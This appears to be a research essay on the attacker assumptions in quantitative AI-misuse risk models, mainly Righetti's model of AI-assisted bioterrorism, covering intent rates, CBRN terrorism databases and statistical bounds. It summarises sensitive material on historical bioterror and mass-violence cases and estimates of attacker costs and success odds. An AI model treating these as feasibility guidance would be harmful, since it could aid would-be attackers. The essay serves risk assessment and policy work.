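# How many people would try to cause mass harm with AI? The assumptions about attackers in quantitative misuse risk models

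## What must a misuse risk model assume about attackers?

A misuse risk model estimates how much harm people might deliberately do with an artificial intelligence system. It combines assumptions about the attackers, their chances of success and the damage a success would cause to calculate the expected deaths, expected dollars lost, or probability of at least one attack per year. Developers and regulators want these figures when deciding whether to release a system and how much to spend on safeguards. Published models cover cyberattacks and biological weapons.

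Quantitative risk modeling comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers can count failures over many hours of operation. Attackers are harder to count because they choose whether to act, very few people have ever wanted to kill on a large scale, and some of those who tried left no public record. Every misuse risk model still includes an estimate of how many people or groups would try, and that estimate usually has less evidence behind it than the model's other numbers.

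### Why a capability test does not measure harm

AI companies test their systems for dangerous capabilities, for instance by checking whether novices perform a laboratory task better with the system than without it. Suppose such a trial finds that AI help enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to complete a task that an attacker would need. If 20 million such people have the money to try, two million more can now do it. If one in a million of those two million tries in a given year, that adds two attempts a year, but if only one in a billion tries, it adds one every 500 years, and the trial result would be the same either way. A convincing finding of no effect would at least put an upper limit on the added harm, but converting a positive finding into deaths or dollars requires an estimate of how many people would use the capability to attack.

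*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, defines such a capability as a potential for harm and notes that actual harm also depends on other things, including the user's intent. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that when company policies trigger safeguards at a given level of capability, nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it.

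A misuse risk model includes assumptions about attackers even if nobody writes them down. For example, anyone who recruits undergraduates for a trial and gives them three months has already made assumptions about the threat actor, meaning the person, group or state that might carry out the attack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers as of April 2026. Magic's was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. For biological and chemical risks, Amazon's policy said only "a non-subject matter expert". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe an attacker.

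Zhang proposes a standard attacker profile with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. This would make tests easier to compare. But a developer could complete the profile without knowing how many such people exist or whether any of them will act this year, because all six attributes describe what an attacker can do and how long they can keep at it.

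### The general formula

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, model misuse with four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

As an invented example, if 50 criminal groups each made four attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. Murray and colleagues keep the number of groups separate from attempts per group, rather than merging them into a single count of attempts, because AI might raise the first by drawing in new attackers and the second by letting existing ones work faster.

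This version suits attackers whom somebody can list. For an attack that nobody has yet carried out there is no list, and modellers start from a whole population instead:

expected attacks per year = people × share able to do it × share who try in a given year

The product of the first two terms is the capable population, the number of people who could carry out the attack if they tried. The last term is the intent rate. Multiplying the capable population by the intent rate and the damage per attack gives the general formula with its factors grouped differently. This regrouping requires an intent rate that holds among capable people. If researchers estimated the rate from the whole population, the model also assumes that ability and willingness are unrelated.

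### A worked example

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the population version to one narrow scenario, in which a lone individual or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. The report, from the AI governance non-profit GovAI, publishes its inputs, so anyone can redo the calculations.

The model has six factors. The number of actors (A) counts people with a given level of education who could also raise the roughly $10,000 to $100,000 needed. Laboratory success (L) is the share of them who could produce a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. Operational success (O) is the share of those who could also deal with obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. Righetti calls the intent rate radicalization (R). The last two factors are the chance that a release escalates into an epidemic (E) and the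 number of deaths if it does (D).

A, L, O and R differ between three education groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with the means. The figures below are baseline estimates, which assume the AI capabilities in question are absent. The top three rows and the intent row are Righetti's summary values, and the other two rows show the results of the multiplication.

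| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in the laboratory (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Would also succeed operationally (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Capable population (A × L × O) | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Intent rate per million people per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

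The bottom row adds up to 0.0087, or about 0.9% a year. An "attack" here means an attempt that gets as far as releasing a virus. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, which makes the total for epidemics 0.17% a year. The detailed tables in the same report use slightly lower values (65% and 26% for operational success, 0.05% for laboratory success among "others"), which give 0.77% for an attack and 0.15% for an epidemic. After rounding, these match the published figures of 1% and 0.15%.

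The 150,000 biology PhDs are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the table but account for about 70% of the expected attacks. They are twenty times as likely as STEM graduates to succeed in the laboratory, and the model assumes they are ten times as likely to try. The baseline result therefore depends far more on their intent than on that of the other 220 million people.

One label in the summary table is misleading. It describes the operational factor as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the text defines the factor as a success rate and the calculation uses it as one. If the label were right, 33% of the PhDs and 67% of everyone else would get through. The total would hardly change, at 0.83% a year instead of 0.87%, so checking it alone would not reveal the error. But the PhDs' share of the total would drop from 70% to 36%, and STEM graduates would become the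 largest source of attacks.

Two other inconsistencies affect the inputs. For people without a PhD, the text describes raising operational success to 50%, on the grounds that anyone who has managed the laboratory work is unusually able. The tables instead show 33% in one place and 26% in another. These may be the mean and median of the same estimate, since 26% is the geometric midpoint of the stated range of 10% to 70%. For the intent rate, an appendix arrives at one person in a billion per year, while the main table has one in 33 million for STEM graduates, a rate 30 times as high.

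### From expected attempts to a probability

An expected number of attacks is not a probability, although the two nearly coincide when both are small. Write λ (lambda) for the expected number in a year. If attacks occur independently of one another, the chance of a year with none is e^−λ, and so

probability of at least one = 1 − e^−λ

If each of n people independently has a small probability p of attacking, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^n. For large n and small p, this is approximately e^−λ, where λ = np. Murray and colleagues use the finite version to combine several routes to the same target. They multiply the chances that each route fails and subtract the product from one, which gives the chance that at least one route succeeds.

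When λ is 0.0087 per year, the expected number of attacks in a year is almost equal to the probability of at least one. Over a century at the same rate, the expected number is 0.87, but the probability of at least one attack is 58%.

The correction also matters for failed attempts. Righetti's evidence for the intent rate is largely events per head of whole populations, so it is fair to apply the rate to all 220 million people in the table, not only the capable ones. That gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide (0.045 by PhDs, 0.6 by STEM graduates and 2 by others) and a 93% chance of at least one in any year. Nearly all would fail. A reader who finds 2.6 a year implausible has reason to lower the rates, or to think they apply only to people who know they could succeed. Righetti leans somewhat towards the second view when he gives PhDs a higher rate.

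Independence is a strong assumption for terrorism, which tends to come in waves. If one attack inspires others, then for the same λ there are more years with no attacks and more years with several. The formula then overstates the chance of at least one attack in a year and understates the chance of several.

### Why the mean exceeds the median

In one side calculation, Righetti estimates how many American adults a year would attempt an epidemic attack. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws every uncertain input at random and records the spread of the results. The median is 0.1, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.0056 and 1.7. The mean is higher than the median, at 0.46, because a few very high results pull it up.

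For example, if a quantity is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1, its median is 0.1 and its mean is 0.37. Righetti often uses the lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities uncertain by factors of ten. Its ratio of mean to median depends on the width of the 90% credible interval, the range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the top of that interval is ten times the bottom, the mean is 1.3 times the median. The ratio rises to 2.7 if the top is a hundred times the bottom, and to 9 if it is a thousand times.

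The hand calculation uses an intent rate of 0.3 per million for biology PhDs, with an interval from 0.03 to 3. If the distribution is lognormal, 0.3 would be the median and the mean would be about 0.8. Using the mean raises the expected number of attacks by biology PhDs from 0.006 to 0.016 a year.

Righetti puts deaths in an epidemic at 2.5 million, and 0.15% of that is 3,750 a year, yet the report gives a baseline of 2,000 "expected deaths". The figures differ because the 2,000 is the median of the simulations, the value that the truth is equally likely to lie above or below. An expected value is ordinarily a mean, and the interval around the 2,000, from 146 to 35,000, suggests a mean of 8,000 or 9,000 if the distribution is roughly lognormal. Anyone weighing a safeguard's cost against the lives it would save needs the mean, because the safeguard is mostly meant to prevent the rare, terrible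 outcomes.

Even the mean estimate may be too low. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates total harm when a few events cause most of it, because it relies on experts' uncertainty about an average, which leaves out much of the variation between events. They would model such extreme events separately.

Lopsided uncertainty also affects the conversion from expected attempts to the probability of at least one. The correct method is to apply 1 − e^−λ to each simulated value and average the results, which gives about 20% for a lognormal with these percentiles. Converting only the median of 0.1 attempts would understate the probability at 9.5%, and converting only the mean of 0.46 would overstate it at 37%.

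### What counts as intent

The intent rate depends on what counts as intent. Some people will tell a pollster that a pandemic would be good for the planet, though a number of them are joking. Some might press a button that killed millions if someone put it in front of them. Very few would start building the means themselves, unprompted, and keep working at it. Righetti distinguishes these attitudes and counts only people who put in at least one month of serious, sustained effort in a given year.

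He very roughly estimates that about 450,000 people in the United States hold beliefs that might lead them to endorse mass death in a poll, while the corresponding median for actual attempts, as above, is one every ten years. A model that took its intent rate from an opinion survey would therefore be wrong by a factor of millions. The button is harder to dismiss, because the difference between a person who would press it and a person who would work for a month is mostly effort, which AI might reduce.

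Defining attackers by their behaviour also has the advantage of excluding motive, so someone who wants to kill indiscriminately and adopts an ideology afterwards counts as much as a committed believer.

The threshold is one month because the task takes at least that long. Righetti assumes that most people who pass it would soon give up, with about a third continuing for three months and 8% for a year. The model's laboratory success rate is low partly because so many stop early, so the intent rate has to include those who quit. This makes the intent rate hard to compare with historical records, since a plot dropped after five weeks seldom leaves a trace. The threshold also excludes people who would spend only a weekend on the project, who pose no risk as long as nobody can succeed in that time.

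An outbreak counts as an epidemic in the model if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years through a pathogen that spreads from person to person. The anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States, which killed five people, meet neither condition. The model counts no deaths from releases that kill fewer than 10,000 people. This omission hardly affects the expected death toll, which would rise by only about 35 a year even if every failed release killed 5,000 people. It matters more for estimating how often attacks will happen, because four in five releases in the model never become epidemics.

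The limit of five people, none of them directed by a terrorist organisation or a state, excludes more attackers than any other part of Righetti's definition. He gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than five members working on weapons of mass destruction. State programmes are also excluded. He chose this limit because lone actors are among the least able attackers today, so AI has the most room to change their prospects. He cites a 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues, which put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 40–50% for "somewhat capable" groups.

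The excluded actors are the ones who might already succeed without AI, so 0.15% a year is not the probability of a deliberate epidemic from all sources. Righetti suggests reading his estimates as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. One could not simply add a fourth column to the table for the missing actors, because organisations and governments number in the dozens or hundreds, they can keep a project going for years, and an intent rate per million people does not apply to them. A model of those actors would have to return to the general formula and start from a list of them.

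## What do terrorism databases record, and what do they miss?

Righetti's intent rates, which run from 0.01 to 0.3 per million people a year, come partly from records of people who have already tried to get biological weapons. Terrorism researchers compiled these records for their own purposes, and they differ on whether to count hoaxes, plots that police stopped, or poisoners with no political cause. A modeller who uses one of their counts also adopts the choices behind it.

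### The main records

The largest terrorism database is the Global Terrorism Database, maintained by START (the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism) at the University of Maryland. The file that START released free to individual researchers lists more than 200,000 attacks from 1970 to 2019. It leaves out violence by governments and may leave out plots that police foiled or plotters abandoned.

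Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched the database for attacks with biological weapons and found 33 in fifty years, about 0.02% of all attacks recorded. These attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Five of the deaths came from the anthrax letters of 2001, and about 751 of the injuries came from a 1984 food-poisoning attack in Oregon by a religious group, the Rajneeshees. Twenty-one of the 33 attacks took place in the United States, and Tin and colleagues attribute most of the anthrax attacks to a single suspect. A misuse risk model needs the number of people who try, so it should count that suspect once, not once for each attack.

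START also maintains a narrower database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events involving non-state groups and individuals. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events between 1990 and 2024, including 309 plots that never reached an attack. Because it includes these plots, this database is better suited to estimating intent. About 132 events involved a biological agent. In half of those, the agent was a toxin, a poison produced by a living organism, such as ricin. Toxins cannot spread from person to person. Only 28 of the biological events reached an attack or attempted attack, and all of those since 2011 have used a toxin.

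With a few doubtful exceptions, the database covers only people with an ideological motive. Binder's team has started a second one for ordinary criminals, which has 71 events so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Leaving criminals out makes a large difference. The twelve individuals who have each killed at least five people with CBRN materials, 203 people in total, all had criminal motives. Excluding criminals also removes four of the five toxin attacks on US presidents since 2012 from the main database. Righetti defines an attacker without regard to motive, so he would need both databases.

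In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) tried to trace every public allegation since 1900 that someone had used, acquired, threatened to use or taken an interest in a biological agent. Carus researched 269 allegations and confirmed 180, of which 137 were threats or hoaxes. Terrorists were responsible for 27 of the confirmed cases, and they used or tried to use an agent in only five of those. The February 2001 revision stops at the end of 2000, before the anthrax letters.

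It is uncertain how long the two Maryland databases will stay current. The University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists its last update as 31 December 2024. The Global Terrorism Database lost its US State Department funding in 2018. According to START's *Message from the Global Terrorism Database Manager* (2019), short-term American and German funding paid for the 2018 data, and the British and German governments later supported further collection. The database was START's most-accessed dataset of 2025, according to the centre's director (Pate, 2025). But START has warned that the shift in federal funding may force it to charge for data, and it already sells academics its dataset on violence in the United States. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) uses a commercial database, TerrorismTracker, which begins in January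 2007.

Counts for past years change too. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced an earlier version of the CBRN database, which had 517 events for 1990 to 2017. Researchers have since added cases from 2000 onward that the earlier version had missed. Different compilers also get very different totals. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates of the frequency of biological crime and terrorism that differ tenfold, from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year, and the share of perpetrators who wanted an epidemic is a further uncertainty.

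### From a count to a rate

To get an intent rate, a modeller divides the number of attempts by the number of people who might have made one and by the years covered. The unit for the denominator is the person-year, one person observed for one year:

intent rate = attempts ÷ (people × years)

Righetti starts from 48 events in the Maryland database between 1993 and 2024, apparently those in which an individual pursued a biological agent. Thirteen of them did not involve toxins. He could learn the education of only about half the people, and at least half of those had a degree, so he assumes that half of the 13 did. The denominator is about 21 million people worldwide who have a STEM degree and enough money, but no doctorate in laboratory biology:

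(13 × 0.5) ÷ (21 million × 30 years) = 6.5 ÷ 630 million ≈ 1 in 97 million per year

He rounds this to 1 in 100 million, or 0.01 per million.

The arithmetic is right, but the numerator and denominator count different groups. The 6.5 have a degree in any subject and may have no money, while the 21 million have a science or engineering degree and at least $10,000. If only four of the 6.5 met both conditions, the rate would fall to 1 in 158 million. But the 21 million is a present-day figure, and there were fewer such people in 1993, so the true denominator is smaller and the rate higher.

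The education data are also incomplete. Binder's companion database of individual attackers has no education information for 393 of its 541 people. Of the remaining 148 people, 105 had at least started university. That share is surprisingly high, given that Binder concludes attackers generally lack chemical or biological skills. Reporters may be more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one. If so, assuming that half of the 13 had degrees is too generous.

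The data are also skewed toward the United States, where about 35% of the 541 operated but only some 4% of the world's people live. Binder thinks the main reason is that American courts and newspapers disclose more. If every other country had as many recorded attackers per head as the United States, the total would be about eight times as high. That correction is far too large for Righetti's denominator, which counts only people with the relevant education and money. He estimates that a quarter or slightly more of them are American, so 35% is only a little high.

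### Who would have wanted an epidemic?

The 13 cases show interest in biological agents, but many of the people involved may not have wanted to start an epidemic. Righetti assumes that unrecorded attempts roughly offset this. Rose Hadshar, whose analysis he also uses, went through organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons and judged whether each would have sought a pandemic agent if the biology of its time had made that feasible. She found one strong case and six maybes, two-thirds of which involved someone with a STEM degree. Her total was about 2.5 cases between 1970 and 2024.

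The table shows how the choice of cases affects the rate. The last two rows use Hadshar's cases but treat the maybes more strictly or more generously than she did.

| Cases counted | Person-years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 (half of the 13 non-toxin cases) | 630 million | 1 in 97 million |
| 2.5 (Hadshar's total) | 1.13 billion | 1 in 454 million |
| 1 (her strong case only) | 1.13 billion | 1 in 1.1 billion |
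| 5 (the strong case and four maybes with degrees) | 1.13 billion | 1 in 227 million |

Righetti's main text reduces all this to two relevant cases in 30 years and converts them to a rate of 2 per 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million. But his appendix gives 630 million person-years for the same period. With that denominator, the rate is 1 per 315 million person-years, about a third of the rate in the main text.

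Hadshar's strong case is Aum Shinrikyo, the apocalyptic Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Carus, Aum tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin and allegedly took an interest in Ebola. This is good evidence that Aum wanted to kill on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it wanted a pandemic, because neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin is contagious. Carus also describes the killing as part of a plan to seize control of Japan, and a pandemic would be a strange way to do that. A strict coder could classify Aum as only a possible case. Righetti's model excludes Aum because the group was too large, yet Aum is the firmest case behind one of his estimates for individuals.

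R.I.S.E., one of the uncertain cases, fits his scenario better. Carus reports that its founders, Steven Pera and Allan Schwander, hoped to kill nearly everyone and give humanity a fresh start. Carus's count of groups that sought mass murder is unclear. In the text, he names Aum and R.I.S.E. as groups that clearly wanted it, but his table of motives lists four terrorist cases of mass murder and gives the total as three.

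Al-Qaeda is harder to classify. It killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 and had begun work on an anthrax weapon in Afghanistan, so it objected to neither mass killing nor biological weapons. But Righetti notes that it directed its scientists towards weapons that do not spread between people. A coder who infers that its leaders feared infecting fellow Muslims might exclude al-Qaeda, while one who infers that they chose what they thought they could make might include it. Hadshar's six maybes include al-Qaeda, Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, and a "World Islamic Front" whose name closely resembles that of a coalition Osama bin Laden announced in 1998. If these three are one case, the six maybes become four.

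Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army. The FBI suspected him of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, but he died in 2008 before any trial. Righetti adds him to a short list of people whose crimes resemble the intent he wants to measure, but the motive Righetti mentions is a poor match. Ivins supposedly wanted political support for his vaccine research, and a few frightening letters would have been enough for that.

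Whether Ivins is counted greatly affects the estimated attack rate among people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Righetti's 150,000 people over 30 years amount to 4.5 million person-years, so a single case gives a rate of 0.22 per million. That is close to the 0.3 per million he assumes for this group, which accounts for most of the expected attacks in his baseline. He reaches 0.3 differently, by raising the rate for PhDs because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, and he cites Ivins as an example. But anyone checking the figure against events would have little besides one disputed case.

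### Missing plots

Binder's team used only public sources and interviewed nobody involved in the investigations. Much never reaches those sources, partly because American state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they deal with themselves, and police sometimes prefer not to publicise a case. Righetti found only three events in the CBRN database labelled "proto-plots", the earliest stage, and thinks the real number must be higher.

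He uses ricin to show how large the gap might be. He counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some of the specialists he consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin. If they are right, the public count is too low by a factor of more than 30.

Part of that gap comes from his use of Wikipedia's list. Binder's criminal database has about 20 ricin events, most within a single decade, and 62% of all its events took place in the United States. If the same share of the ricin events were American, there was roughly one public American case a year, and the specialists' figure would be about ten times the public record.

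Righetti's model implies that a similar correction applies to epidemic weapons, though nobody knows whether one does. At his rate for STEM graduates, 0.03 per million, there would be about 19 attempts over 630 million person-years. The databases would then have recorded about one in ten attempts if they contain two, or one in three if all 6.5 of the earlier cases count.

Some CBRN plots are missing because the plotters switched to conventional weapons. Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, and at least 12 of those led to a conventional plot. In 2016, for example, a British couple planned a ricin attack before turning to a bomb. Binder suggests, but doesn't claim to have shown, that many successful conventional attackers may first have considered a CBRN weapon. Investigators of a bombing might never learn that the bomber had considered one.

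Databases can also overcount. START built its CBRN databases partly because most earlier ones gave all sources equal weight and included events with little checking that they had happened. Even in the current version, 22 of China's 24 events come from 1998, when the Chinese government attributed them all to one group.

### Waves of attacks

An average rate can be a poor guide to any particular year. The CBRN database averages about 17 events a year over its whole period, but no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Binder traces the main peaks in attacks to three organisations: Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. Since 2021, every recorded attack has taken place in Ukraine or Russia. At least 43% of all the attacks occurred during insurgencies, a setting with little bearing on how many science graduates elsewhere might act alone.

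Attacks by lone attackers also come in waves. Righetti cites figures showing that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, half of them by people with no connection to a group. Vision of Humanity's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026) attributes 93% of fatal attacks in the West since 2021 to lone attackers. A rate based on the organisations of the 1990s could easily be wrong for lone attackers. It is also unclear what would start a wave of biological attacks. Even COVID-19 did not noticeably increase al-Qaeda's or Islamic State's interest in biological weapons, according to research Righetti cites.

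The way researchers search for cases can also create apparent trends. In Carus's final version, 19 of the 27 confirmed terrorist cases date from the 1990s, which he saw as a sign of growing interest. When he had found only 12 cases, three were from that decade. Recent cases are easier to find, so some of the increase may reflect better records. The increase also did not last, as Binder finds that ideologically motivated CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000.

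### How much can two events establish?

Suppose the record were complete and contained exactly two real attempts. If attempts are independent and the underlying rate is constant, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution:

probability of exactly k attempts = e^−λ × λ^k ÷ k!

Here λ is the expected number of attempts over the whole period. The chance of seeing two or more attempts is less than 5% if λ is below 0.36, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is less than 5% if λ is above 6.3. The 90% confidence interval for λ therefore runs from 0.36 to 6.3, about an 18-fold range. Dividing by 630 million person-years gives a rate between one attempt per 1.8 billion person-years and one per 100 million.

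The top of that range, 0.01 per million, is the rate that Righetti's main text derives from two cases. His model uses 0.03 per million, which is above the range and so is plausible only if the record is incomplete. If the two attempts belonged to the same wave, they would be closer to one independent event than two. The interval for a single event runs from 0.05 to 4.7 expected events, a factor of more than 90.

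Changes over time are just as hard to detect. Dolnik gives the example of nuclear incidents, which doubled in 2001, but only from two to four. If the underlying rate had stayed at two a year, chance alone would produce four or more in about one year out of seven.

No lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic. When a record contains zero events, it is still possible to calculate an upper bound. With an annual rate r, the probability of N years without an event is e^−rN. Setting this equal to 5% gives

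upper bound on r ≈ 3 ÷ N

Fifty years without an event therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 6% a year. Righetti's baseline for an epidemic is 0.15% a year, and at that rate there would be a 93% chance of seeing none in fifty years. If the true rate were 1% a year, close to his estimate for a world with much more capable AI, the chance would still be 61%. Ruling out the baseline would take about 2,000 years without an epidemic.

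Even fifty years may be too long a period to use. If lone attackers have had any realistic chance of success for only the last 15 years, the upper bound rises to 20% a year.

### Does an empty record mean that few people want this?

*Biological warfare and bioterrorism* concludes that the risk of a sophisticated attack with mass fatalities is low, because few terrorists have contemplated using biological agents, fewer have made a serious effort to develop them, and fewer still have tried to use them. Carus reviews much the same history but finds abundant evidence that some people wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents, and thinks they lacked the ability to carry out their plans.

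A record with no successful attacks limits only the product of the capable population and the intent rate, not either one separately. With a bound of 6% a year, if 89,000 people could carry out an attack, the total Righetti gives for his baseline, the intent rate among them could be at most about 0.7 per million. If only 1,500 could, it could be as high as 40 per million. The second case is far more dangerous if AI gives many more people the ability to act and they are as willing as the few who already have it.

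Failed and abandoned plots are more informative. If few people wanted biological weapons, there should be few plots of any kind, whereas if difficulty were the main obstacle, there should be more plots, most of them ending early. In the CBRN database, about 21% of events involving a biological agent reached an attack or attempted attack, compared with about 52% of those involving a chemical agent. This suggests that difficulty is the main obstacle, although some of the biological "plots" may have been idle interest that would have faded anyway. But the database records only about 132 biological events worldwide in 35 years, half of them involving toxins, so it seems unlikely that many people want to cause epidemics unless the database misses nearly all of them.

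Some people may never start an attack because they assume they would fail, so even a complete list of plots could understate how many would try if the task were easier. Modellers can at least avoid counting the difficulty twice. A rate based on completed attacks is already low partly because attacks are hard, so multiplying it by a low probability of success would reduce the estimate again for the same reason. Modellers need to count attempts instead, including the hopeless ones, which are the most likely to be missing from the data.

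## What do other violence and extremist beliefs suggest about intent?

With two relevant cases in thirty years, the intent rate is uncertain by a factor of nearly twenty, so modellers also look at more common kinds of violence. The United States, for example, has had hundreds of mass shootings, enough that chance makes the annual rate uncertain by only about 6% either way. Modellers can use shootings as a reference class, meaning a set of past events that supplies a rate for an event with little or no record. But they must still judge how much rarer it is to intend to cause an epidemic than to intend a mass shooting, and there is hardly any evidence on that.

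Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with four kinds of violence. He also tries starting from the number of people whose beliefs could justify mass death and estimating how many of them would act.

### Rates from other violence

The table below repeats his calculations, using counts that he took from published research and from Wikipedia.

| Act | Events | People × years | One event per | Events per million people a year |
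|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 845 | 250 million × 42 | 12 million | 0.080 |
| Public mass shootings only | 158 | 250 million × 42 | 66 million | 0.015 |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 6 | 333,000 × 54 | 3 million | 0.33 |
| US serial killers, 1980s | 768 | 250 million × 10 | 3.3 million | 0.31 |
| US serial killers, 2010s | 117 | 250 million × 10 | 21 million | 0.047 |
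| Plots to kill a US president since 1945 | 32 | 175 million × 79 | 430 million | 0.0023 |

After rounding, all six match the rates in his appendix, but most of the denominators are too large because he applies a recent population to the whole period. If the United States had an average of 200 million adults between 1976 and 2018, the rate of mass shootings would be 1 in 10 million, not 1 in 12 million. The serial killer rates match only if 768 and 117 are totals for a decade, but their source dates from 2016, so it cannot cover all of the 2010s. If the 117 killers were counted over six years, the recent rate is 1 in 13 million. These corrections matter less than the doubts about whether the comparisons are apt.

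Righetti treats the rate of US mass shootings as a ceiling and guesses that epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer. Only 158 of the 845 shootings were public, and many of the others presumably involved families or other crimes, so the lower rate for public shootings is a better guide to indiscriminate killing. Even that rate may be too high for a worldwide model, because research he cites puts the US rate at four to six times that of other countries. If it is five times higher, the rate elsewhere would be about 1 in 330 million.

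However, a count of completed shootings leaves out people who gave up and people the police stopped, and the death toll may not reflect what the attackers wanted. Torres (2016) describes in *Agential Risks* how the two Columbine school attackers built 99 explosive devices and converted propane tanks into bombs. They killed 13 people, but if the propane bombs had worked, all 488 people in the cafeteria could have died.

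**Airline pilots.** Of everyone in the table, a pilot who crashes a full aircraft comes closest to pressing a button that kills strangers. The pilot already has the means and the act takes minutes, so the rate probably far overstates how many people would spend a month on a weapon. Many of these pilots may also have mainly wanted to die. The rate could be too low in one respect, because airlines screen pilots and the public includes people who would never pass. The 90% confidence interval, based on only six events and excluding suspected cases, runs from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 1.5 million.

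**Serial killers** keep up a secret and dangerous activity over separate murders, so they are a better match than pilots for the persistence that a biological attack would need. But they choose their victims one at a time, which is nearly the opposite of indiscriminate killing. The count includes only killers whom the police identified, so the true rate is higher. The count has also fallen sharply since the 1980s, which is a reason not to treat any rate of violent intent as constant.

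**Presidential plots.** Righetti considers this rate "reasonably close to a best guess". Plots against a president often take planning, and the record includes failed ones. The rate is too high in that wanting to kill one politician is much more common than wanting to kill hundreds of thousands of people. It may be too low because there is only one possible target, armed guards protect the president, and some plots never become public. He assumes these errors roughly cancel out. The motive can also be unclear. He cites a description of Thomas Crooks, who shot at Donald Trump in 2024, as someone intent on mass violence who happened to pick a political rally.

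He also tries counting individuals who resemble the attacker he has in mind. From 15 case studies that Torres published in 2018, he accepts about three as close matches: Ted Kaczynski, who sent mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society; Seiichi Endo, who worked on biological weapons for Aum Shinrikyo; and Eric Harris, one of the Columbine attackers. He adds Bruce Ivins. From this he supposes that between 0.5 and 3 people with science or engineering degrees would pursue epidemic terrorism over twenty years, if it were feasible. Dividing by twenty years and by the 21 million people with such degrees gives an annual rate between 1 in 840 million and 1 in 140 million.

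That range is similar to the weapons-based rates but isn't independent of them, because Aum and Ivins appear in both. Harris was a school student without a degree, and none of the four is known to have produced a weapon that could spread from person to person.

### From beliefs to attempts

Estimating intent from beliefs does not require past attacks on this scale. Torres's 2018 article describes three groups whose extreme members might want an epidemic. Apocalyptic believers think destroying the world would save it. Misanthropes hate humanity, or think ending life would reduce suffering. Radical environmentalists want far fewer people or the collapse of industry.

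*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) gives a similar list for groups that might try to destroy humanity or civilisation. It replaces general misanthropy with strong negative utilitarianism, the view that minimising suffering matters above all else, which could in theory justify ending human life. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this view. They add that many apocalyptic believers are harmless because they expect someone or something else to end the world and only prepare for it.

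Righetti calculates the number of attempts from the three groups by multiplying a series of estimates. The low and high values below are his. The middle value is the geometric mean of each pair (the square root of their product), which suits quantities that are uncertain by large factors.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 15 to 64 | 210 million | 210 million | 210 million |
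| Share with a relevant belief | 0.05% | 0.16% | 0.5% |
| Share of those who support an extremist version | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Multiplier, because these beliefs are already extreme | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of extremists who act violently each year | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Share of violent attempts that aim at a pandemic | 10% | 22% | 50% |
| Attempts per year | 0.00035 | 0.1 | 28 |

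The middle column gives about 330,000 believers, 27,000 extremists and 0.1 attempts a year, the same as the medians of his simulation. One attempt every ten years among 210 million people is an annual rate of 1 in 2.1 billion per person. If science graduates are no more likely to try than anyone else, the 20 million science graduates worldwide with enough money would make about one attempt a century.

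The bottom row runs from one attempt in nearly 3,000 years to 28 a year. His simulated interval, from 0.0056 to 1.7 attempts a year, is much narrower because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. The simulation assumes that errors in the inputs are independent. If he has misjudged how extreme these communities are, several inputs could be wrong together, and the interval should be wider.

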